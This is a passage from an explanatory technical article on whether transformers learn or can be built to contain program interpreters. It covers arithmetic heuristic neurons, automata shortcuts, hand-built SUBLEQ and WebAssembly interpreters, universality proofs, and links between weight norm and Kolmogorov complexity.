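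*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether three Llama-3 models use the same neurons for bare sums, word problems and Python code. It found a shared set of neurons, and removing them hurt performance on all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one fixed over 97% of additions and subtractions. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations of one circuit. That is plausible, but these neurons help produce the answer, so copying their activations partly copies the answer.

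*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons for the ones digit and the tens digit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, much like the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Several models therefore do arithmetic with many small rules, though these rules can be parts of an organized adder. The three Llama studies used models from 2024 with at most eight billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current models. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

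### Skipping the steps

With longer numbers, the carry is harder to avoid. The school method works from right to left and remembers whether it is carrying a 1. Computer scientists call a machine like this, with a limited set of states and a rule for moving between them, a finite automaton. If its state after step *t* is *q*ₜ and the input at that step is *σ*ₜ, then

*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, *σ*ₜ)

where δ is the transition rule. Computing the states in order takes as many steps as there are inputs, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

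A model can often find a carry without tracking it through every column. In 3,472 + 2,529, the tens and hundreds columns each sum to 9, so each passes on whatever carry it receives. The ones column sums to 11, so it always produces a carry, which here reaches the thousands column. The carry into any column therefore depends only on the nearest column to its right that does not sum to 9, and an attention head could look at that column directly. A model that writes its answer from left to right needs something of this kind, because it must write the thousands digit first. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes most of the wrong digits that models write in long additions to an incorrect internal carry.

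*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that shortcuts exist for every finite automaton. Each input corresponds to a table that gives the next state for every current state. Two neighbouring tables combine into one table of the same size, so a network can merge the tables in pairs, then merge the results, until one table is left. For 100 inputs this takes seven rounds. The toy machine's shortcut, which reduces a list of instructions to one multiplication and one addition, works on the same principle.

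Many automata have even shorter shortcuts, whose number of layers does not grow with the input. A theorem by Krohn and Rhodes breaks these automata down into counters that wrap round, such as parity, and memory cells that inputs can set or leave alone, such as the carry. One transformer layer can compute parity by using attention to count all the 1s at once and its MLP to determine whether the count is even. Some automata, such as one that tracks the order of five shuffled objects, almost certainly have no constant-depth shortcut, because one would mean that two complexity classes most theorists believe to be different are the same.

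Transformers also learn shortcuts in training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. The best run for each automaton scored above 99% on new sequences. The networks had seen at most a million sequences, far too few to memorize the task.

However, these networks were less accurate on strings with unusual numbers of ones, and much less accurate on strings longer than those in training. Random strings of 100 bits nearly always contain between 35 and 65 ones, so a network that computes parity by counting them has little chance to learn whether 80 is even. A network that tracked the state step by step would not depend on the total. Liu and colleagues produced such networks by training transformers to write out each state and to favour recent tokens, and these stayed accurate on longer inputs. Shortcuts might also explain why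 some networks in the previous section were accurate on short inputs but resisted decompilation.

### What rules imply about interpreters

The argument against interpreters is roughly this. Addition has a short, exact procedure, and training data contains many explanations of it, yet models learned to add with pattern detectors. Most of what language models do is messier than addition, so they probably use pattern detectors for the rest too.

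One reply is that adding, like the tasks in the decompilation study, is a single function and does not need an interpreter. The experiments also required an answer in one pass, which leaves little room for a procedure with many steps. How a network adds is therefore weak evidence about what it does when a prompt describes an unfamiliar procedure. Even for a single task, a model that uses heuristics may also contain exact computation, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes after finding heuristics in comparisons of quantities.

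A second reply, which I find more persuasive on the evidence, is one that the toy machine makes concrete.

Its MLP could apply the three operations to the eight numbers with 24 rules, such as "if the instruction is 'double' and the number is 3, write 6". Each rule is as narrow as any neuron in Llama3-8B. But with a mechanism to fetch the next instruction, the same 24 rules could run all 59,049 ten-step programs. Someone who disabled the rules one at a time would find a bag of heuristics and could easily miss the interpreter they belong to.

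Whether the rules form an interpreter therefore depends on whether they respond to a replaceable instruction and whether anything supplies them with one instruction after another. The arithmetic studies offer only partial evidence on this. The same adder handles numbers, months and hours, so it resembles a reusable instruction and passes the test of shared components. But the swaps that turned 1995 into 1998 and moved sums between prompts changed only the program's data. An operator such as "+" is a very short program, and Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it. This resembles four overlapping circuits with a selector more than one mechanism that reads instructions.

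Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model completes the prompt "(4 + 5) * 3", which is the nearest thing here to running a sequence of instructions. The features for 4 + 5 push the model toward answering 9, but they also feed circuits that use 9 as an intermediate value on the way to 27. Features that reflect the type of expression seem to favour the circuits that lead to 27. This is a flexible way to combine circuits, but we can't tell from one expression whether the model could combine them in any order a program might require.

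The heuristics and shortcuts show that a trained network can get many different cases right, though not all, without a general procedure. An interpreter built from learned rules might likewise run most combinations of instructions but fail on a few for no obvious reason.

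## Interpreters built by hand in transformer weights

Researchers can find out whether a transformer can be an interpreter at all by choosing its weights themselves, but this doesn't show whether training produces one. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput et al., 2023) describes a transformer designed to run any program in a simple machine language. The program is part of the input, so a single network can run them all, whereas the Tracr compiler produces a different network for each program.

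That input is a grid of numbers with one column per token position. Some columns form a scratchpad for whatever the network is processing, others form a memory for data, and the rest hold the program, one instruction per column. Every column has an address, which is its position written in binary with −1 in place of 0. The scratchpad also contains a program counter, the address of the instruction to run next.

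One pass through the layers runs one instruction and outputs an updated grid, which becomes the input to the next pass. This makes the network a looped transformer. Unlike a language model, it can overwrite any column, and its attention heads can copy from later columns as well as earlier ones.

### A computer with one instruction

The machine language has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ(a, b, c) means:

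```
mem[b] = mem[b] - mem[a]
if mem[b] <= 0: go to instruction c
otherwise: go to the next instruction
```

With enough memory, a list of these instructions can carry out any computation. Here is a three-line program that tests whether 10 divides 25. The grid has eight columns. Column 0 is the scratchpad, columns 1 to 4 are memory and hold 0, −1, 10 and 25, and columns 5 to 7 hold the program:

| Column | Instruction | Effect |
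| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | SUBLEQ(3, 4, 7) | Subtract 10 from the number in column 4. If the result is 0 or less, go to 7. |
| 6 | SUBLEQ(1, 2, 5) | Subtract 0 from −1. The result is always negative, so go to 5. |
| 7 | SUBLEQ(1, 2, 7) | Subtract 0 from −1 and go to 7 again. |

In this design, a program halts by reaching a last line that repeats forever and changes nothing. The first pass through the network goes as follows.

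1. An attention head fetches the instruction. The program counter is 5, or 101 in binary, which the scratchpad stores as (+1, −1, +1). The head uses this as its query and the column addresses as its keys. Address 5 scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and every other address scores at most 1, so the head copies (3, 4, 7) into the scratchpad. It also attends to the scratchpad itself, which mixes in the old contents, and the MLP in the same layer removes them.
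2. Two heads in the next layer read the data. One uses address 3 as its query and copies the 10, while the other uses address 4 and copies the 25.
3. MLPs subtract in three stages. They flip the bits of 10, from 001010 to 110101. They add 1 to get 110110, which stands for −10. Then they add 25 (011001) and drop the final carry, which leaves 001111, or 15.
4. A head writes the result. Column 4 has the address that matches *b*, so it receives the 15 in place of its 25.
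5. MLPs set a flag to 1 if the result is 0 or less, and to 0 otherwise. They then use the flag to choose the next program counter.
6. A last MLP rounds every bit back to exactly +1 or −1, because attention never puts all its weight on one column and the copies are slightly off.

The choice in step 5 shows how a network with no "if" statement can branch. Let *p*₊₁ be the address of the next line and *p*_c the address to jump to. The new program counter is

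2 ReLU(*p*₊₁ − flag) + 2 ReLU(*p*_c − (1 − flag)) − 1

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If the flag is 0, no entry of *p*_c − 1 is above 0, so the second term vanishes and the formula returns *p*₊₁. If the flag is 1, the first term vanishes and the formula returns *p*_c. Here the result is 15, so the flag is 0 and the program counter moves to 6. The whole run takes five passes:

| Pass | Column | Subtraction | Next column |
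| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 25 − 10 = 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | −1 − 0 = −1 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | −1 − 0 = −1 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 7 |

The program halts with −5 in column 4, so 10 does not divide 25. If column 4 had started with 20, the program would have halted after three passes with 0. Giannou and colleagues count nine layers for the whole cycle, because they fit part of the subtraction into the layer before it. The later *Loom* paper counts ten for the same design.

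This network meets the definition of an interpreter exactly. The weights are *U*, columns 5 to 7 are *p*, and the memory is *x*. Changing the last number in column 6 from 5 to 7 gives a program that subtracts once and stops, leaving 15. The network also passes the harder version of the swap test, where the experimenter intervenes partway through a pass. If the experimenter replaces the fetched (3, 4, 7) in the scratchpad with (1, 2, 7) just after the first layer, the machine halts with 25 still in column 4.

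### More instructions, and a design that only looks like an interpreter

Programs that can only subtract get long, so Giannou and colleagues extended the design to let each instruction also name one of several built-in functions, such as matrix multiplication. The network needs nine layers plus the number its deepest function requires. Its width grows with the number of functions, but only logarithmically with program length. With 13 layers, it can invert matrices or train a small neural network described in its input.

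*ALTA* (2024) presents a compiler in the style of Tracr whose language, unlike RASP, can express loops. One of its example programs is a SUBLEQ interpreter that needs only three layers per instruction. The interpreter also removes the separation between program and memory, so a program can rewrite its own instructions as it runs. However, it needs a much wider MLP, with a number of rules proportional to the cube of the number of values a memory cell can take. For 256 values, the cube is about 17 million.

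A network can also have a program counter and run a program line by line without being an interpreter. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that simulates an ordinary computer by writing out its steps as text. Its weights contain one group of attention heads for each line of the program. All the groups fetch their data at once, and an MLP keeps only what the current line's group fetched. Editing a line of the program means editing the weights, so by the definition used here this is a fixed circuit, even though its intermediate values match the program's step by step. Swapping the running value would therefore not distinguish it from the SUBLEQ machine, so one would have to look for the instruction itself.

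### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

A language model cannot overwrite its memory as the SUBLEQ machine does, since it can only add tokens to the end of a text. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes an interpreter that the company Percepta built to work within this limit. It runs WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set into which existing compilers can translate languages such as C. The program is in the prompt, and the network writes a log of the run, one token at a time. To compute 3 + 5, the program pushes 3 and 5 onto a stack, adds them and outputs the result. The log lists the values 3, 5 and 8 and the change in stack height at each step (+1, +1, −1).

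Entries in the log never change, so the network has to compute the machine's current state from them. It uses attention in two ways to do this, one of which is to compute running sums. For example, a head that attends equally to all three steps gets the average of +1, +1 and −1, which is 1/3, and multiplying by the number of steps gives the current height, 1. The network computes the position in the program the same way.

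The other use is to find the value most recently stored at a given address. Each attention head works with keys of only two numbers, so an address *j* becomes a point in the plane. With the signs arranged so that the method works, the key is (2*j*, −*j*²) and the query for address *i* is (*i*, 1). The score is

2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)²

which is highest when *j* = *i*. For address 3, the keys for addresses 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5.

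Two-dimensional keys also make the search fast. Ordinary attention compares the query with every earlier token, so each step takes longer as the log grows. When the keys are points in a plane, the best match is the point furthest in the query's direction, and a standard geometric data structure can find it in time proportional to the logarithm of the number of points. For a log of a million tokens, that means about 20 comparisons instead of a million. Tzamos reports a speed of more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and a run that solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

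The network has seven layers, a residual stream of width 36 and 18 heads per layer. The code printed in the post implies about 64,000 weights in those layers, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

### Were the weights compiled or trained?

If Percepta had trained this network, it would be direct evidence that training can produce an interpreter, but accounts differ on whether it did. Maxim AI's *Computation Beyond Tool Use*, a post on a software vendor's blog, describes the network as trained, while a comparison on the project page for *Loom* lists the network's weights as "constructed or trained, unspecified".

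The confusion probably began with the original post, in which Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter". But his next sentence mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights", and he describes no training data or training run for the interpreter. Percepta's GitHub page is fairly strong evidence that the weights were compiled, since it describes the published code as a tool to "compile programs directly into transformer weights". The *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, an outside developer's translation of that code, lists "analytical weight construction" among the parts still to be translated. Because Percepta compiled the weights, the system shows what a small transformer can do but doesn't show what one would learn through training.

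Tzamos also proposes compiling individual programs into the weights, so that they no longer need to be in the prompt. That would make them faster to run, but each program would be a fixed circuit like those Tracr produces.

### Loom's fixed-size state

*Loom* keeps the looped design of Giannou and colleagues and makes it more practical. It implements 22 types of instruction in eight layers, and its default version has 4.7 million weights and room for a program of 928 instructions. A compiler translates a subset of C into these instructions, and the programs that run on Loom include a Sudoku solver and a playable game of Snake.

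The extra instructions need few extra parts because all 22 share one subtractor. An early layer recognizes the instruction and prepares two numbers whose difference is the required result. For example, subtracting 0 from a number copies it. The subtraction takes one layer instead of three, and a check of all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers found no errors.

In this arrangement, knocking out the subtraction layer would break every program at once, as expected if many programs share components. But the layer has no access to the program and only subtracts the numbers it receives from other layers, so such damage alone is not enough to identify a layer as the interpreter.

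| | Giannou and colleagues | Tzamos | *Loom* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Instructions | SUBLEQ only | WebAssembly | 22, including SUBLEQ |
| Where the program is | columns of the grid | tokens in the prompt | columns of the grid |
| How memory changes | overwriting a column | adding to the log | overwriting a column |
| How steps repeat | the layers run again on the whole grid | the network writes more tokens | the layers run again on the whole grid |
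| Origin of the weights | set by hand | compiled | set by formula |

Each step in Loom takes the same amount of time, no matter how many came before, but a program has to fit in the grid. Percepta's log can keep growing, though this makes lookups slightly slower.

### A processor inside a language model

These networks only run programs, but other developers have put similar machinery inside working language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes arithmetic circuits compiled without training into Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model from Alibaba. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes Qwenputer, which added layers to the same model that act as a complete 32-bit processor, and its successor, QwenPU. The added processor can run a 260,000-parameter language model written in C.

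Interpretation on this scale is very slow. The large model processes about 53,000 tokens for each token the tiny model writes, or about 25,000 for each character. Chawla and Dhiman compiled a different small story generator directly into added layers as a fixed circuit, which needed only one token per character.

For the direct route, the story generator had to be trained with heavily restricted arithmetic, because the host's number format is exact only for whole numbers up to 256. It predicts text less well than the tiny model on the processor, with a loss of 1.145 bits per character against 0.894. Because the two generators are different models, the factor of 25,000 is not a clean measure of the overhead of interpretation. Still, it illustrates why a network under pressure to be fast might end up with a fixed circuit for any task it performs often.

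### Why one pass is weaker than a loop

Without its loop, the SUBLEQ machine would need nine new layers for every instruction it runs. Testing whether 10 divides 25 takes five instructions, or 45 layers. Testing 1,005 with the same three-line program takes 201 instructions, or 1,809 layers. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so some runs will be too long for it.

Shortcuts like those Liu and colleagues studied help with some programs. For example, a network could test whether a number is divisible by 10 by checking its last digit. An interpreter can't rely on shortcuts, because it also has to run programs that have none. If its instructions shuffle five objects ("swap objects 1 and 3"), it almost certainly cannot run instruction lists of every length in one pass.

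No choice of weights lets a transformer produce the output of every halting program in a general-purpose language in a single pass. The number of operations in a pass over *n* tokens grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. By the time hierarchy theorem, some programs always halt but need more time than any such power allows.

A loop removes this limit by running the same layers again. A chain of thought also removes it, because each new token requires another pass and the tokens already written serve as memory. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) summarizes earlier theory showing that a transformer that may write a number of steps polynomial in its input length can solve the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

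A looped transformer needs somewhere to store results as well as extra passes. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), discusses a construction in which a loop reproduces *m* written steps in *m* passes. The construction also needs *m* additional token positions, a wider residual stream and more attention heads, so we cannot attribute its power to the loop alone.

### What universality results prove

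The general theory uses Turing machines, an idealized kind of computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules. The table determines what to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine.

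Bates wrote software that turns any rule table into a transformer without training. His example is a machine with six states and five symbols that checks whether brackets balance. For the input "()", the machine halts after nine steps, and the transformer reproduces each of them. Because the rule table is in the weights, this network can only check brackets. The software can build a network for every machine, but that alone does not provide a single network that runs them all.

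Some Turing machines are universal, which means that they can simulate any other Turing machine by reading its description from the tape. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) applies its construction to a universal machine. The result is a single transformer of fixed size and numerical precision that can compute anything computable, as long as the prompt describes the right machine. This transformer is an interpreter in the full sense, and the description in the prompt is its program.

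The simulation is extremely slow because the network stores the tape in its text, which it treats as a queue, and so has to repeatedly copy the tape's contents to the end. According to a comparison by Bates, each step of the simulated machine takes a number of tokens proportional to the length of tape in use. An older construction by Wei, Chen and Ma needs only one token per step, but its network has to get slowly wider as the runs get longer.

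These proofs show that suitable weights exist if the network has unlimited steps and memory. Real systems are limited because Loom's grid has a fixed size and a language model's context window eventually fills up. The proofs also don't show whether training would find those weights. Other weights exist that store a separate circuit for each of a thousand programs, and training could find those instead.

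*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a construction somewhat closer to networks that training might find. It proves Turing-completeness for ordinary softmax attention, whereas many earlier proofs assumed that an attention head picks out exactly one position, which real heads only approximate. The proof uses an extension of C-RASP, the dialect that researchers have linked to length generalization, and for arbitrary inputs it needs a way to encode the relative positions of tokens. Jiang and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks that require non-linear arithmetic, but learning such a task is much easier than learning a universal machine.

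There are reasons to doubt that training would produce designs like these. Loom multiplies its attention scores by 10 to make its heads pick out one column, and Bates multiplies his by 9,999. Many designs set aside separate parts of the residual stream for each variable. The components are also of little use alone. A head that fetches instructions achieves nothing until something else can carry them out, while training proceeds by small changes that each have to improve the network's predictions. Bates offers his software partly as a way to study whether a hand-built solution would survive further training. It might not, since even light training changed the variables in the sorting network that Lindner and colleagues compressed. Giannou and colleagues think language models could conceivably contain similar subroutines, but they caution that their construction has nothing in common with how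 such models are trained.

Trained language models are probably large enough to contain an interpreter. Percepta's has about 64,000 weights in its layers, while the smallest Llama model in the arithmetic studies has more than a billion. Trained models also already have some of the necessary parts, since an induction head's lookup is most of what fetching an instruction requires.

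## Whether training should favour a stored program

A language model can contain an interpreter only if training produced one, because nobody sets the model's weights by hand. One argument for expecting this is that an interpreter can make the network simpler. Suppose a network has to perform a hundred tasks. It could learn a hundred separate circuits, or one interpreter and a hundred short programs. If the programs are much smaller than the circuits, the interpreter and its programs are simpler overall, and a training process biased toward simple solutions would favour them.

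For some kinds of network, recent mathematics makes "simple" precise. The claim that training actually finds the simplest solution is much less secure.

### Program length and weight size

The standard measure of a function's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. "Output 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s" is a short program, even though a table of its answers for every 20-bit input has over a million entries. For most tables of that size, no program is much shorter than one that lists every entry.

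Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that K(f) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant that is the same for every function. The constant is the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. If a function has a 500-bit program in language A, and an interpreter for A takes 3,000 bits in language B, then 3,500 bits are enough in B.

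Training does not measure program length, and no algorithm can compute K(f) in general. But training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In its basic form, this amounts to penalizing the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay can make a network that has already memorized its training data switch to a rule that also works on new data, an effect called grokking. This suggests some link between small weights and simple rules, and Tiberiu Musat proved one in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*.

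### The theorem and its construction

The theorem covers looped transformers whose weights are all multiples of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. Their context grows by one blank token per pass, so they never run out of memory. For any function *f* that some program computes and that has an output for every input,

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

Here θ is the list of weights, and ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power *p*. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to *p* = 2, but the theorem holds for every *p* ≥ 1. The minimum is over all networks of this type that compute *f*, and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Since no non-zero weight is smaller than δ, the left side is roughly the smallest number of non-zero weights needed to compute *f*.

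One half of the proof turns a network into a program. A program can describe a network with *N* non-zero weights by listing each weight's location and size. Each location takes about log₂ *N* bits, so the list takes about *N* log₂ *N* bits. The list and a fixed simulator together form a program for *f*, so their combined length cannot be less than K(f). *N* therefore cannot be much smaller than K(f) / log₂ K(f).

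The other half turns the shortest program into a network, and that network is an interpreter with a program stored in its weights. It has three parts:

1. The store is a square grid of weights, each either 0 or δ. The program's bits determine which entries are non-zero. There are 120 ways to place two non-zero entries in a 4 by 4 grid, so two weights can represent any 6-bit program. In a larger grid, the location of each weight carries more bits, which is where the logarithm in the theorem comes from.
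2. The reader recovers the grid one entry at a time, using one pointer for the row and another for the column. The column pointer picks out a column, say (δ, 0, δ). The reader adds δ in the current row, subtracts δ from every row, and replaces negative numbers with 0. If the current row is the third, this gives (0, 0, δ), whose sum is the wanted entry. The pointers then move on, and the entry goes into the context.
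3. The fixed machine waits until the reader has finished. It then decodes the pattern back into the program and runs it on the input. It is a simulated Turing machine with three attention heads. Two copy the contents of the neighbouring tape cells, and the third sends the contents of the current cell to every position.

The weights of the fixed machine depend on neither the program nor the input. Replacing the program with another of the same length requires changing only the grid.

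### What the numbers come to

For a 1,000-bit program, the formula gives 1,000 / log₂ 1,000, or about 100 non-zero weights, plus the weights needed for the fixed machine. An arbitrary yes-or-no table over 20-bit inputs has 1,048,576 entries, so it needs about a million bits, or about 52,000 weights. Not counting the fixed machine, a function with a short program therefore needs about 500 times fewer weights than a typical function on the same inputs.

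These figures include only the leading term, which is a poor guide at this scale. For a 1,000-bit program, the paper's formula gives an 11 by 11 grid, whose 121 entries, each either zero or non-zero, cannot hold 1,000 bits. A larger grid can, but it needs a larger reader, with up to 11*b* + 10 weights for a grid of width *b*. The total is smallest for a grid about 38 entries wide, with 271 non-zero weights for the program and up to 428 for the reader. That makes about 700 weights instead of 100, still without the fixed machine. For the million-bit table, the same calculation gives about 168,000 weights instead of 52,000. A reader with fewer weights might lower these totals, but the theorem is about how the number of weights grows for very long programs.

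### When an interpreter is not worth its cost

The fixed machine's cost becomes negligible as programs get longer, but a real network has to pay it in full. Suppose an interpreter costs 10,000 bits, and each task needs either a 100-bit program or a 1,000-bit circuit of its own. (These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured them in a trained model.)

| Tasks | Separate circuits | Interpreter and programs |
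| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 bits | 10,100 bits |
| 10 | 10,000 bits | 11,000 bits |
| 12 | 12,000 bits | 11,200 bits |
| 100 | 100,000 bits | 20,000 bits |

Here the interpreter is worthwhile from the twelfth task on. If each circuit took only 150 bits, the interpreter would need more than 200 tasks to be worthwhile.

Circuits can also save weights by sharing parts. Feucht and colleagues found an adder in Llama-3.1-8B that the model uses for both ordinary sums and questions about months. A network can reuse such a part without storing any program as data. Sharing probably provides much of the saving when tasks use the same few operations in a few fixed arrangements. An interpreter has a clear advantage only when the tasks combine those operations in many different orders.

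The choice of language also affects which function counts as simplest. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the example of a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, computed modulo 19, fits equally well and maps 0 to 9. A language with a short name for the cubic would make it the simpler choice. They also note that the constants become large when a universal method is compared with specialized ones that use background information.

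They propose measuring program length relative to the information already available. For example, if a language model has already learned to run code that appears in its prompts, the interpreter no longer counts towards the length, and storing another program would add little more than that program's own length. The simplicity argument is therefore stronger for a model that has other uses for an interpreter than for one that would need to learn it from scratch.

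### What the smallest network may look like

The theorem shows that storing a long program as data, with a general mechanism to run it, adds almost nothing to the minimum number of weights. It gives the size of the smallest network but not its organization. Many networks besides the construction might also come close to that size, and the smallest one could mix its program with the mechanism that runs it so thoroughly that nobody could separate them. The shortest program for a hundred tasks might itself be a set of shared subroutines with a selector.

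Reading a stored program can add a great deal of time, because the reader needs one pass for each entry in the grid. A 38-by-38 grid takes 1,444 passes before the program starts. The weight norm does not measure this time, but a language model has a limited number of layers per token, which favours fixed circuits.

For networks without loops, the comparable measure of simplicity is circuit size. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studied residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running vector, as in a transformer. Jacot's measure sums the absolute values of the weights, counting a weight more heavily if it affects the output more. Minimizing this measure nearly minimizes the number of logic gates needed to approximate the function, although in the worst case the resulting circuit could have the square of the optimal number of gates. The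 result applies only to functions hard enough to approximate that halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. The measure also differs from ordinary weight decay.

A short program can require a large circuit if it runs for many steps. For example, a three-line program that repeats a step a million times may need a circuit with a million copies of that step. An interpreter without a loop may also need a separate copy of its circuitry for each step it runs. A preference for small circuits is therefore a much weaker reason to expect an interpreter than a preference for short programs.

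A network also doesn't need an interpreter to benefit from simplicity. In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024) converted short programs with loops into feedforward networks that are fixed circuits, with every repetition written out. These networks are large, but their descriptions are short because each repeated part can be described once, along with the number of copies. Chatterjee and Sudijono proved that if a short program produced the data, the network with the shortest description among those that fit a random sample will probably be right on most new inputs. For testing whether numbers up to a million are prime, a sample of about 14,000 numbers would give an error rate of about one in a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

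### Whether training reaches the simplest solution

All these theorems are about the best possible network, which gradient descent may never reach. Shaw and colleagues tested this with a training objective that charges a transformer for the length of its description as well as for its errors. The theory behind the objective uses another interpreter, which stores its program in learned vectors placed before the input. The test task was parity, and they also used a compiler to set the weights of one transformer to a simple solution:

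| Starting weights | Objective | Description length | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | errors only | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | errors and length | 2.8 million bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | errors and length | 870 bits | 100% | 100% |

The objective clearly favoured the simple solution, but training from random weights found a solution whose description was over 3,000 times longer. Parity is unusually hard for transformers to learn, so this may be an extreme case. However, Shaw and colleagues had similar trouble with a two-layer network that only had to reproduce its input.

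Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether training would at least keep an exact solution it started with. They gave small recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, initial weights that solved formal-language tasks exactly. Gradient descent moved away from the solution on all three languages they tried, whether they penalized squared weights, absolute weights or nothing. On balanced brackets, the penalty on squared weights raised the test loss from 0.8% to 4.4% above the theoretical optimum. A penalty on description length mostly kept the exact solutions or found shorter ones that were nearly as good, but gradient descent cannot optimize that penalty, so they used an evolutionary search.

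Their explanation is that a weight's size is a poor measure of the information it holds. The number 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes more digits to specify. A penalty on squared weights also favours splitting one large weight into several small ones. If ten neurons carry the same signal, ten weights of 0.1 have the same effect as one weight of 1, but their squares add up to 0.1 instead of 1. Musat's theorem limits both effects by fixing the smallest possible weight, but the number formats used in practice allow far smaller ones. The experiments don't contradict the theorem, which makes no claim about gradient descent. The theorem also links weight decay to optimal compression only when the penalty strength suits the complexity of the task, whereas Abudy and colleagues used a single strength in their gradient-descent runs.

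Training might also favour simple functions if more settings of the weights produce them than produce complicated ones. Musat investigated this for very wide looped networks with independently drawn random weights, and the partial results were negative. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost none of the networks drawn ever produce any output.

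Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, took a related approach, which does not need weight decay. Consider a Bayesian learner that starts with all weight settings in some range equally likely, gives more credit to those that predict the data well, and averages their predictions. Bushnaq proved that over *N* predictions

total error ≤ C(w\*, ε) + Nε + total error of w\*

where w\* is any setting of the weights, ε is a tolerance that one can choose freely, and errors are in bits. C(w\*, ε) is −log₂ of the fraction of weight settings that behave like w\* to within ε on every possible input. If that fraction is 2^−1,000, then over 100,000 predictions the learner does worse than w\* by at most 0.01 bits per prediction on average, plus ε. The bound holds even if later inputs are quite unlike earlier ones.

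In the corresponding bound for a learner that averages over programs, program length replaces C. Bushnaq therefore conjectured that a network learner might do as well as a program learner, apart from the tolerance and a constant for specifying a universal machine in the weights. This constant again accounts for the interpreter. Bushnaq thinks the conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures and has not managed to prove it for transformers that use a chain of thought. The difficulty is that weights a program does not use can take any value, and stray values tend to disturb the computation.

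Even a proof would not show that training finds an interpreter. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point rather than averaging over all weight settings, so it could miss an interpreter even if interpreters were common among good solutions.

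## Transformers trained to run programs they are given

A theorem about the smallest possible network does not show what gradient descent will find. Researchers can study that more directly by putting a program in a network's input, training the network to predict what the program does, and then testing it on programs that were not in the training data. The first attempts date from 2014, and in 2026 a small transformer ran all its test programs without error.

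### Early attempts

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on short Python programs. One program starts with 8584, adds 920 eight times in a loop, then adds 1500 and 7567 and prints the total. The network read each program one character at a time and then had to write its output, which is 25011 for this program. Before training, it had no information about what "+" means or that 7 comes after 6. Because it read each program only once and had a fixed amount of memory, Zaremba and Sutskever left out nested loops. Longer numbers and more deeply nested operations made the task harder. When scoring each digit, they gave the network the correct earlier digits, so one mistake could not cause errors in later digits. Since they tested only the network's answers, we can't tell whether it had an interpreter or a collection of heuristics.

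Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, designed a network that separates the interpreter from its programs. One recurrent network, the core, runs every program, and each program is a vector in a separate memory. At each step, the core receives the current program's vector and observations, such as the digits at a few pointers. It outputs which program to call next, with what arguments, and whether to return to the caller. For example, to add two numbers, the program ADD repeatedly calls ADD1, which adds one column, and LSHIFT, which moves all the pointers one column left.

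A single core learned to add, to sort and to turn 3D car models to a standard view, using 21 subprograms in all. Reed and de Freitas then froze the core and trained only two new program vectors for finding the largest number in a list by sorting the list and moving to its right-hand end. The new program was correct on every test, and the old ones worked as well as before.

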